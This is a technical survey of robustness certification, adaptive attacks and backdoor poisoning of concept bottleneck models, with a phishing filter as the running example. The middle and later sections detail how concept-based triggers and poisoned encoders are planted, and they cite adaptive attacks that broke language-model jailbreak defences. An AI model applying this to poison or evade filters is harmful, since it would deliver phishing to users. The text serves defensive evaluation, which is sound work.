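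*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classified one photograph correctly by a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to erase that margin. A network built with L = 1 was guaranteed to keep its answer under any change shorter than 0.24.

Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, by multiplying the limits for each layer. For an ordinary network, the result is usually far too high to be useful. They get a better limit by building the network from layers that never stretch distances, for example with weight matrices that only rotate their input. They also have to train for large margins, or the guarantees will be correct but cover only very small changes to the input.

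Certifying robustness is harder for email because most language encoders use attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with guarantees comparable to those for image networks. They also warn that the software that calculates guarantees can overstate them. A common method approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the guarantee too large. A flaw in one published program let a model appear certified on 98.42% of test digits, although attacks could succeed within the certified distance.

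### SPECTRA and its reported gains

Sridhar's proposed hardening method, SPECTRA, rewards a model during training for a larger minimum change in concept space. The study tested it on 15 of the 200 bird species, using 312 attributes as concepts and a linear label predictor.

| Strength of the reward | Accuracy | Reported minimum change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
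| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

The abstract reports that the minimum change rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline, but no model in the table achieved both. The model with a minimum change of 4,250 lost 10.6 points of accuracy, and the one that lost only 2.0 points had a minimum change of 14.3.

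The larger figure also cannot be a true minimum. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing one photograph's scores with those of a photograph that the model assigns to a different species changes the decision. The smallest change that does this therefore cannot be longer than 17.7, and its average cannot be in the thousands. Even 14.3 is hard to believe. If a photograph's minimum change were that large, every photograph with a different prediction would have to differ from it on at least 205 of the 312 attributes.

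The paper's method may explain the inflated numbers. By default, its algorithm calculates a change that leaves all the losing species exactly tied, which is usually larger than necessary. Training can also increase the calculated distance to a rival species by giving both species nearly the same weights and separating them by their constants, so that the concepts hardly affect the choice between them. In the phishing filter, dividing every weight by 1,000 and setting the constant to +1 would raise the example message's minimum change from 0.47 to 284, but the filter would then block every email.

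Sridhar argues that a larger minimum change in concept space also makes attacks on the pixels harder, but the Lipschitz bound does not support this. Suppose one unit of input change can move the time pressure score by 10 but the attachment request score by only 1. Moving time pressure by 0.5 then takes an input change of 0.05, while moving attachment request by 0.3 takes an input change of 0.3, so the larger concept change is easier to cause. SPECTRA also trains the encoder, which may change the encoder's sensitivity.

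The study shows attacks on the input for only two photographs, and both attacks fooled the undefended model but not the defended one. The smaller gains, such as the rise from 0.46 to 1.97, are at least possible, and they suggest that training can move decisions away from the boundary in concept space. The study does not establish that this protects the model against altered inputs.

### Randomised smoothing

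Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any classifier, without any need to know L. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than R can alter that decision, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

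Here σ is the spread of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning decision, pB is the probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.10, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. The guarantee works because a small change to the input shifts the range of noisy copies too little to overturn a 90-to-10 lead. More noise increases R for the same vote, but it also makes the model less accurate and the vote closer.

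The operator has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image and required 95% confidence. By their rule for two classes, a vote of 900 to 100 guarantees about 0.12 instead of 0.13, and even a unanimous vote guarantees only 0.26.

A majority vote complicates the audit record because no single one of the system's 1,000 sets of concept scores produced the decision. With a linear label predictor, the operator can instead average each score over the noisy copies and apply the formula once. A theorem that Brau and colleagues describe also covers such averages. Suppose σ is 0.10 and the averaged scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Apart from sampling error, no input change shorter than 0.084 can then move any score across 0.5 or get the message delivered, so the guarantee covers the main content of the record as well as the decision.

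### A guarantee against flipped concepts

For changes to whole concepts, Zhang and colleagues instead add noise by flipping each concept at random with probability ρ, and again take a majority vote. The certificate then accounts for the worst effect an attacker's own flips could have on the vote.

Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the winning decision has 80% of the vote. For any one concept, 70% of the noisy copies leave it alone and 30% flip it. If an attacker flips that concept beforehand, these proportions swap. In the worst case, the winner's 80% consists of all the copies that left the concept alone and a third of those that flipped it. After the swap, the winner keeps 30% + (1/3 × 70%), or 53%, which is still a majority. The decision is therefore safe against any single flip. For a choice between two decisions, the same method gives these requirements:

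| Probability of flipping each concept | Vote needed to withstand one flip | Vote needed to withstand two flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | 78.6% | 90.0% |

A CBM with hard scores and a linear label predictor doesn't need this procedure, because an evaluator can add up the weights directly. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, the filter's logit is 2.5. Flipping the attachment request lowers the logit to 0 and the filter delivers the message, so one flip is enough to change the decision. Smoothing is useful when a more complicated component sits between the flips and the decision, such as the image generator that Zhang and colleagues used.

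Neither guarantee covers an attacker who rewrites an email freely. The guarantee against concept flips assumes that the attacker changes concepts in the generator, so it does not apply to pixel changes that make the encoder misread an image. The other guarantee covers only small changes to whatever the operator adds noise to. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the generator's latent code, so their results do not cover pixel changes either. With a plain majority vote, both guarantees protect only the decision, and the concept scores can still change. Neither guarantee provides a way to detect tampering with the training data.

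### How much a certificate is worth

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that certificates end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it, because no attack within the stated limit can succeed. They regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical systems, even though real attackers may make larger ones. They also argue that a model can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify if inputs with different correct labels are far enough apart. Phishing emails often don't meet this condition, since a fraudulent invoice may differ from a genuine one by a single account number.

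Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision, but it does not show that the current decision is correct. If a phisher has already disguised a message well enough, the filter may certify the decision to deliver it. Even a classifier that gives every input the same answer can certify all of its decisions.

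An attacker can also exploit this gap. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Shadow Attack makes changes that exceed the certified limit but are hard for people to see. The altered image then receives its own certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, so operators should show certificates only to trusted users.

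A certificate's coverage also depends on how it measures distance. A colour photograph 300 pixels square has 270,000 colour values, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing each value by one step would be invisible, but the change has a Euclidean length of √270,000/255, or about 2.0, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not cover it.

The value of a certificate depends on whether the attacker has to stay within the certified limit. Someone who can alter a sensor reading only slightly might have to, but an email's author does not. Brau and colleagues describe early work that certifies text classifiers against a set number of edits. Such a guarantee could stop a few misspellings from fooling a phishing filter, but not a complete rewrite of the email. An organisation can still use certificates to compare versions of a model, provided it does not present them as proof that the filter stops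 phishing.

### Testing a defence with adaptive attacks

Without a certificate that covers the real attacker, the evidence for a defence has to come from attempts to break it. An attack may fail only because the defence interferes with it. In gradient masking, for example, the defence distorts the gradients that the attack follows but leaves the harmful inputs in place. Tests with unmodified attacks are therefore of very limited use, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built with knowledge of the defence after its designers have fully specified it. If the designers change the defence in response, the evaluators have to design a new attack.

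Designers often miss attacks that break their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Later work casts some doubt on that conclusion. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. It was tested on 24 defences against AutoAttack, a standard test suite. For ten models it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples, and for the rest it did about as well or better. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own. Automated attacks give evaluators a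 stronger starting point, but a failed search is still weak evidence that a model is safe.

Defences for language models have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to find successful prompts had a 100% success rate against the Circuit Breakers defence on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 defences against malicious prompts and another that bypassed all eight it tested. The benchmark's own adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries, with feedback that can include the defence's explanations. A CBM that displays its concept scores would give an attacker similar feedback.

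The attack on a hardened CBM should fit its defence. For a model trained with SPECTRA, evaluators should attack the concept values before the encoder squeezes them to between 0 and 1, because scores near 0 or 1 give the attack almost no gradient. For a smoothed model, they should optimise the average result over many noisy copies. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes useful preliminary checks for signs of gradient masking, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box results. It also measures changes in several ways so that a model cannot pass by resisting only one kind.

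### Comparing the defences

According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when the search for new attacks continues throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack included in that search. A phishing filter trained once on a fixed set of rewritten emails would probably not withstand new rewrites.

Adversarial training substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. Across four benchmarks, their accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The CBMs that Sinha and colleagues hardened this way also lost accuracy on unaltered bird photographs. Training can also be very resource-intensive. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model that used 300 million generated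 images to reach 74% accuracy under attack.

Margin training with a limit on L has improved recently. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs than CIFAR-10, their largest model reached 57.0% accuracy, with 41.2% of answers both correct and guaranteed against changes of length up to 0.14. When they trained for a guarantee against changes of length up to 1, accuracy fell to 41.0% and the guaranteed share to 22.4%. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison scored 91.0%.

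Smoothing works with an existing model but requires running it many times for each input. Mangal and colleagues note that, to save time, researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

| | Adversarial training | Margin training with a limit on L | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Searching for attacks throughout training | Specially designed layers and training | Often 1,000 or more model runs per input |
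| Accuracy without an attack | 93.6% on CIFAR-10, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model (Bunzel) | 92.7% on CIFAR-10 with generated training images (Hu and colleagues) | Falls as the operator adds more noise |
| Accuracy under attack | 75.3% on CIFAR-10 against a standard set of attacks | 81.7% on CIFAR-10, guaranteed up to length 0.14 | 49% on ImageNet, guaranteed up to length 0.5 (Cohen and colleagues) |
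| Guarantee | None | Certain, if the limit on L and the software are correct | Holds with a chosen level of confidence |

The 81.7% and 75.3% results in the table were measured against attacks of different sizes, so they do not show that margin training is more robust than adversarial training. For the 75.3% result, an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, such a change can have a length of 1.74, about twelve times the limit used for the 81.7% result.

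For the phishing filter, adversarial training is the most practical choice, because designers can train on rewritten emails without having to define a distance between messages. Throughout training, they should generate new rewrites against the current version of the filter, and check and relabel a sample as they would when testing input attacks. If a rewrite removes the time pressure but keeps its old label, the encoder will learn to predict time pressure in calm emails.

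## Poisoned training data and pretrained parts

Anyone who can edit the training data can deliberately add false labels. A CBM learns from both concept labels and verdicts, so an attacker can falsify either or both. False concept labels can make the encoder misread a phrase. Combined with false verdicts, they can also teach the label predictor a hidden rule, such as to deliver any email that shows a certain combination of concepts.

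### A trigger made of concepts

Suppose a larger version of the phishing filter scores 100 concepts, including "mentions a public holiday", "contains a table" and "ends with a postal address". These three are uncommon and of little use for detecting phishing, so reviewers rarely look at them. An insider takes some phishing emails from the training data, labels all three concepts as present and changes the verdict to "legitimate". The trained filter works normally on other mail, because few emails have all three. An accomplice later adds a holiday greeting, a table and an address to a phishing email, and the filter delivers it.

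A linear label predictor partly exposes such a trigger, because the trigger concepts need negative weights. To lower the example message's logit from 1.65 to −1.95, those weights must add up to −3.6. Split evenly among three trigger concepts, that is −1.2 each, and a reviewer might question why a postal address counts so strongly as evidence that a message is harmless. If there are 20 trigger concepts, each weight is only −0.18, which is easy to overlook in a list of 100. A neural network could respond only to the full combination of trigger concepts, so the trigger would not be obvious from its weights.

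Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. The main experiments on this kind of attack used triggers of 20 concepts chosen from a list of 116, which allows about 10²² combinations.

### CAT and CAT+

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed two such attacks, CAT and CAT+, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*. The attacker can read all the training data and alter a small share of it, but does not control the training process or the model's design. For each poisoned example, the attacker leaves the photograph unchanged, sets the trigger concepts to fixed values and changes the class label to a chosen target.

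CAT fits a simple classifier to the concept labels and picks the concepts that matter least for recognising the target class. It then sets them all to 1 if most concept labels in the dataset are 0, and to 0 if most are 1. CAT+ builds the trigger one concept at a time, adding the concept and value most strongly associated with the target class. Choosing 20 concepts this way took less than 30 seconds.

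The main tests used the bird photographs, with 20 of the 116 concepts as the trigger, and the animal photographs, with 17 of the 85. The label predictor was a small neural network. In the table, success is the share of pictures from other classes that the model assigned to the target class when the trigger was present.

| Pictures and share poisoned | Accuracy without trigger: CAT | Accuracy without trigger: CAT+ | Success: CAT | Success: CAT+ |
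|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, none | 80.7% | 80.7% | – | – |
| Birds, 2% | 80.4% | 80.3% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| Birds, 5% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| Birds, 10% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| Animals, none | 84.7% | 84.7% | – | – |
| Animals, 2% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Animals, 5% | 80.9% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| Animals, 10% | 76.1% | 77.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The attack's success depends heavily on which concepts form the trigger. Randomly chosen triggers succeeded at most 5.8% of the time on birds and 9.0% on animals. For an evaluator, the low poisoning rates are the most worrying. With 1% of the bird data poisoned, CAT+ succeeded 57.7% of the time, and accuracy without the trigger did not fall. At 10%, that accuracy fell by five to nine points, which would probably prompt questions.

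The 93.0% is also far from typical. It applies to one target species. When Lai and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 different targets, CAT+'s success rate ranged from 0.03% to 95% and averaged 34%, barely above CAT's 31%. The paper's text also overstates some results on a third dataset, a set of animal pictures. It reports a 93.8% success rate for CAT+, but the highest figure in the matching table is 79.7%.

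Counting the photographs labelled as each species would have exposed the bird attack. With 200 species, each makes up about 0.5% of the photographs on average. Relabelling another 10% of the photographs as the target species makes that species about 21 times as common. A phishing filter has only two classes, so moving 1% of emails from one to the other would not stand out in the same way.

### From concept scores to real inputs

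To measure all of these success rates, the researchers ran the encoder on a picture and then overwrote the scores of the trigger concepts. A real attacker would have to produce those scores through the input, so Lai and colleagues trained an image generator to make small changes to each bird photograph so that the poisoned model would predict the trigger concepts. In this end-to-end test, the attack succeeded on 53.29% of photographs, compared with 93.01% when the researchers set the scores directly. Both figures are for 10% poisoning and the same favourable target species.

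Even the lower figure assumes a powerful attacker, because training the generator requires access to the finished encoder, which the rest of the poisoning attack does not need. An attacker with that access can often cause wrong decisions in an unpoisoned model too. The study does not report how often similar input changes fool an unpoisoned model, so the backdoor's contribution to the 53.29% is unknown. Evaluators should run the same input attack on an unpoisoned copy of their model and report the difference.

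The gap between the two tests may be smaller for email, because a sender can add a holiday greeting and a table to a real message, whereas a photographer cannot change a bird's beak. The encoder then scores the trigger concepts correctly, and the attacker needs no access to the model. Nobody appears to have measured this.

### What people and detection tools noticed

Altered concept labels are hard to spot, according to the first version of the CAT study (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Large concept datasets already contain missing labels, mistakes and subjective judgements, so a few more odd values look like ordinary errors.

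The 2026 version tested this with 60 sets of bird concepts, half of them poisoned. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Three computer vision experts classified 52%, 48% and 48% of the sets correctly, and three runs of GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, got 43% to 48%. The paper emphasises F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, and the highest expert score was 0.67. That expert flagged 59 of the 60 sets as poisoned, and flagging all 60 would give the same score.

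The test was harder than a real audit. The experts had instructions not to rely on the photographs or class labels, although comparing the concepts with the photograph is the obvious way to find false concepts. They also judged records one at a time. A single poisoned record may look like a careless annotation, but hundreds with the same 20 values would be much more suspicious.

Lai and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a standard backdoor detector. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern of pixels that would make the model assign any image to that class, then flags classes for which the pattern is unusually small. It flagged two of the 200 bird species, neither of which was the target. This is unsurprising, because the attack had not altered any pixels in the training photographs, so there was no pattern to recover.

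The result covers one model poisoned with CAT, so it is weak evidence about detection in general. A fairer test would run the same kind of search on the concept scores, where the trigger is. This would take little computing power because the search would cover 116 scores instead of a whole photograph.

### ConceptGuard

The best-developed defence against these attacks is ConceptGuard, which Lai, Yang and colleagues designed for CBMs in *Guarding the Gate* (2024). (An unrelated filter for language models has the same name.) ConceptGuard groups concepts by the similarity of their descriptions, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote, so a trigger confined to one group can corrupt only one vote.

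With 5% of the training data poisoned, and the trigger again written directly into the concept scores, the attacks succeeded as follows:

| | Birds, 4 groups: CAT | Birds, 4 groups: CAT+ | Animals, 6 groups: CAT | Animals, 6 groups: CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.7% | 89.7% | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| ConceptGuard | 11.6% | 17.2% | 13.7% | 9.2% |

Accuracy without the trigger stayed about the same on birds and rose by about three points on animals. But the defence's effectiveness depended heavily on the number of concept groups. With four groups of animal concepts, CAT succeeded 48.8% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. With five, CAT+'s success rate rose to 67.5%. A defender has to choose the number of groups without knowing which attack, if any, has taken place.

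ConceptGuard also comes with a guarantee. If the winning class has N₁ votes and the runner-up has N₂, no trigger can change the decision as long as

number of trigger concepts ≤ (N₁ − N₂) / 2.

Each trigger concept can corrupt at most one group, and each corrupted group can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee therefore covers at most two trigger concepts with four groups, or three with six, and the tie-breaking rule usually lowers these limits to one and two. The tested triggers had 20 and 17 concepts, so the good results in the table were measured outside the guarantee's limits.

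The defence probably worked because it broke the trigger into weaker pieces. Spreading a 20-concept trigger over four groups leaves about five concepts in each, and in the CAT+ experiments a five-concept trigger succeeded 28% of the time at this poisoning rate, compared with 88% for 20 concepts. An attacker who knows the groups could choose a few strong concepts from each. Guaranteeing safety against a trigger with 20 concepts in 20 different groups would require at least 40 groups. Each group would then have fewer than three bird concepts, far too few to tell 200 species apart.

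The proof also assumes that a classifier is unaffected if its group contains no trigger concept. But CAT changes the class labels of the poisoned examples, and every group's classifier learns from those labels. On the bird data, all four classifiers lost four to six points of accuracy after the attack. The guarantee therefore strictly applies only if the poisoned examples keep their original class labels.

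### Backdoors in a downloaded encoder

Checking every label does not help if the pretrained encoder already contains a backdoor. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² Attack*, planted one in CLIP without adding any pattern to the images. They scored each training image for an ordinary concept, such as water, and gave the highest-scoring 1% a false class label. They then trained the last layers of the encoder together with a classifier. The model learned to treat the concept as the trigger, so in the paper's illustration it classifies a duck on water as a boat.

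On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with each of the ten main trigger concepts, while accuracy on other images fell from 98.1% to between 96.4% and 97.8%. The result for "airplane" means little because it was both the trigger concept and the target class. But "engine" and "headlight" also worked every time when the researchers relabelled only 0.1% of the images. On two datasets with more classes, the attack succeeded between 90% and 96% of the time.

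Standard defences did not remove the backdoor. After retraining on clean CIFAR-10 images, the success rate of BadNets, an older attack that adds a patch of pixels, fell from 100% to 0%, but the concept attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Across five defences and three datasets, the concept attack's success rate never fell below 80%. Two detectors built for pretrained encoders also missed it. Like Neural Cleanse, they search for a small patch, which this attack does not use.

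Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control of training, such as a dishonest supplier. They did not build a CBM on the altered encoder. An organisation building one would discard the supplier's classifier and add its own concept layer. The encoder might still represent ducks on water as boats, causing the new layer to score the wrong concepts, but this has not been tested.

Related work suggests that backdoors can survive such changes. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in a pretrained image model that stays inactive until a customer adapts the model to a new task with a learned prompt. It then activates only when the prompt is used and the image contains a trigger. Testing the downloaded model alone would miss the backdoor, so evaluators have to test the assembled filter.

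In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the attacker plants the backdoor using a temporary concept layer, so the delivered model has its original architecture. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) builds backdoors from concept directions inside a network. A post-hoc CBM computes its scores from the same kind of direction. None of the five defences tested in the 2026 paper neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. The paper also argues that detecting the backdoor in the finished model amounts to a statistical test that is probably infeasible. If that is right, a buyer cannot rely on inspecting the model and needs to know who trained the encoder and how.

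### Why named concepts may still help

An attacker can manipulate a prototype network, whose explanations consist of unnamed parts, without the explanations revealing it. Besides replacing bird prototypes with pieces of cars, Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in a prototype network that classified skin lesions and bone x-rays. A small patch in a corner of the image reversed about 85% of diagnoses. The network's explanation usually highlighted plausible areas elsewhere in the image and not the patch. In a second version of the attack, the explanation also included misleading evidence for the new diagnosis. Examining the prototypes beforehand did not reveal the backdoor because none of the images illustrating them contained the patch.

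They argued that a standard CBM should be harder to fool in these ways. It has no stored image pieces to swap, because training ties each concept to labels that people provide. A person can also compare a named concept with the image, which is easier than interpreting a highlighted area. They did not test this argument. They also wrote that no research on backdoors in CBMs existed, although Lai and colleagues had released the first version of the CAT study in 2024.

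CAT shows that attackers can poison the labels instead of swapping the concepts, but comparing the predicted concepts with the input can still expose some attacks. In the end-to-end bird attack, the poisoned model has to predict features that the bird does not have, and anyone who checks the photograph can see the error. The comparison fails when the trigger concepts are really present. If a phishing email contains a holiday greeting, a table and a postal address, its concept record is accurate and only the rule connecting those concepts to the verdict is wrong.

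### Acceptance checks

Before accepting a model, an evaluator should establish where its parts came from. *CatBack* (2025) lists three ways to introduce a backdoor: poisoned data, altered training code and altered weights. The organisation therefore needs to record who supplied each batch of emails, who labelled it and who could edit it later, and to keep fingerprints of the training code and encoder file. The encoder's fingerprint should match one that the supplier publishes separately from the download. A match shows that nobody changed the file after its release, but not that the supplier trained it honestly.

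Analysts should then relabel a random sample of emails without seeing the existing labels. If an attacker has poisoned 2% of the data, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned email. At 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of 2,995. One bad label will look like an ordinary mistake, so analysts should look for a pattern, such as errors that nearly always label phishing as legitimate or come from the same account. They should also relabel the 20 emails that score highest on each concept, because the attack on CLIP altered that kind of example. For 100 concepts, that adds at most 2,000 emails.

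Evaluators can next search the training data for concept combinations that occur more often than expected. Suppose the three trigger concepts appear in 4%, 5% and 10% of 50,000 training emails. If the concepts were unrelated, about 50,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 10 emails would have all three. An attacker who poisoned 1% of the data would have added 500. A computer can quickly check all 161,700 sets of three from a list of 100 concepts. This search can also catch larger triggers, since a 20-concept trigger contains 1,140 such sets. Related concepts also occur together for innocent reasons, so evaluators should start with combinations whose emails nearly all have the same verdict. The search could miss a trigger made mainly of common values, such as the absence of several rare concepts. Evaluators should also search the trained label predictor for small sets of concept changes that would release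 most blocked test emails.

Retraining on subsets can show where a suspicious rule came from. The evaluator leaves out one annotator, supplier or month at a time, retrains the label predictor and compares its decisions on emails that contain the unusual combinations. If these emails are delivered only when one annotator's work is included, that work needs a full review. This check will miss an attacker who spreads the poison across many sources, and it cannot be applied to a downloaded encoder whose training data is unavailable. For such an encoder, the evaluator can train the same concepts on another supplier's encoder and read the emails on which the two models disagree most.

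Finally, a separate team should plant known backdoors in copies of the training data and encoder to measure how many the checks find. The copies should cover triggers made of concepts, phrases that mislead the encoder, and several poisoning rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 2%. Because CAT+ failed almost completely for some bird species, the team must first confirm that each backdoor works. The people running the checks should also receive some clean copies, without being told which, to measure false alarms. If the team plants 20 backdoors independently and the checks find all of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the checks find at least 86% of backdoors of that kind. The team should then destroy the poisoned copies so that nobody deploys one by mistake.

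## Review and correction by human analysts

Checks before deployment will miss some false concepts and hidden rules, so organisations often rely on analysts to catch the resulting errors. The analyst should notice and correct a wrong concept score, and the filter should then make a better decision. But the analyst may overlook the wrong score or change one that was right, and even an accurate correction can leave the decision unchanged or make it worse. Early tests examined only whether accurate corrections improved decisions, because a program replaced the model's scores with the true values.

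### What people did with six concepts

Bogani and colleagues studied 705 people, of whom 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Some participants got no help, some saw only the model's label, and others also saw six concepts marked as present or absent. A fourth group could switch those concepts on and off and see how this affected the label. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

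| Participants' accuracy | No help | Label only | Label and visible concepts | Label and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). But they did not do significantly better than participants with no help, so the concepts may mainly have stopped the wrong label from misleading them. Participants who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than those who saw only the label.

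Of the 87 people who could edit concepts in the phishing study, 31 (36%) never did. Editing did not improve accuracy, which was 82% on emails where participants changed at least one concept and 83% on the rest. Participants changed 22% of the concepts that disagreed with the reference labels and 9% of those that agreed. The encoder got about 90% of concepts right on the full test set. At these rates, someone who saw 60 concepts over ten emails would change about five correct ones and one wrong one, because correct concepts are much more common.

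Some of those edits may have been reasonable, since the reference labels came from language models. When two of the researchers labelled the study's emails themselves, they initially agreed on only 74% of the concepts. Although the model's accuracy was 92.3%, its encoder detected only 7% of the test emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment. An analyst who kept seeing that concept marked absent might soon stop looking at it.

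Editing worked better on the bird photographs than on the emails. Participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. Their accuracy was 88% on photographs where they made an edit and 79% on the others. As with the emails, about a third of participants never edited anything. Without them, the editable group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The people who chose to edit may simply have been more attentive, although excluding the non-editors made no comparable difference on the emails.

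Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing is most useful when people find the task difficult and the concepts easy to identify. Identifying an "operational tone" takes more judgement than spotting a striped chest in a photograph. For a phishing filter, this favours concepts such as "asks for a password", which attackers also tend to find harder to leave out of their messages.

The participants were members of the public and faced no attacker. The researchers had removed the senders' addresses, which analysts would normally check, and half of the emails were phishing. If reviewers were 83% accurate on both phishing and legitimate emails, but only 20 in every 1,000 emails were phishing, they would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 167 legitimate emails. Only about 9% of the emails they flagged would be phishing.

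### Experts and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology tried to tell melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs. The model was right on seven of the ten. Seven participants edited the model's concept predictions, making 93 edits in total, but only 14 edits changed its diagnosis. The participants who made edits were 78.6% accurate and the others 78.0%, although a study this small could easily miss a useful improvement.

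The experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82% of the photographs where they made no edits and on 66% of those where they did. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people who did not edit trusted the model too much, since the model was right only 70% of the time. But people are more likely to edit when they already disagree with the model, which could also explain the difference.

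In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Players who also saw the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, chose the best move more often than those who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042). Editing the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further.

In the two studies, Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the experts' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 as exploratory or uncertain rather than straightforward corrections, because the person changed a concept more than once or chose a value in the middle of the range. An audit record that stored all these edits as corrections would be misleading. Analysts need a separate "what if" mode, and the log should mark an edit as a correction only after the analyst confirms it.

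### Correct edits that make the decision worse

Edits in these two studies mostly made the concepts more accurate but often did not improve the model's decisions. In the small phishing filter, even a correct edit can do harm. Suppose a phishing email is urgent, asks the reader to open an attachment and reads like routine business mail, so all three true scores are 1.

| Step | Time pressure | Attachment request | Operational tone | Logit | Probability | Decision |
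|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's scores | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.72 | Blocked |
| Analyst corrects the tone | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.44 | Delivered |
| Analyst also corrects the attachment request | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | Blocked |

The encoder's two errors had cancelled each other out, so the filter released the email when the analyst corrected only one of them. To prevent this, the filter can check after each edit whether the unreviewed scores could still reverse the decision. If they could, it should hold the email until the analyst has reviewed them.

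Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied this problem in hybrid models, which add unnamed values to the concepts. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(S) is the model's average error after those corrections and R(∅) is its average error before any. A positive value means that the corrections made the model worse.

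The proof uses a model whose unnamed value can be interpreted only together with the encoder's original score. In a phishing version, suppose an attachment request should add 1 to an email's risk score and a hijacked sender account should add 3, but hijacking is not a named concept. The unnamed value is 1 if the attachment score and the true hijacking status differ, and 0 if they match. An email with both features should get a risk score of 4.

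The encoder misses the attachment request and scores it 0, so the unnamed value is 1. The filter correctly infers from this value that the account is hijacked and gives a risk score of 3. The analyst then correctly changes the attachment request to 1, but the unnamed value stays at 1. The filter now infers that the account is safe and lowers the risk score to 1, which increases the error from 1 to 3.

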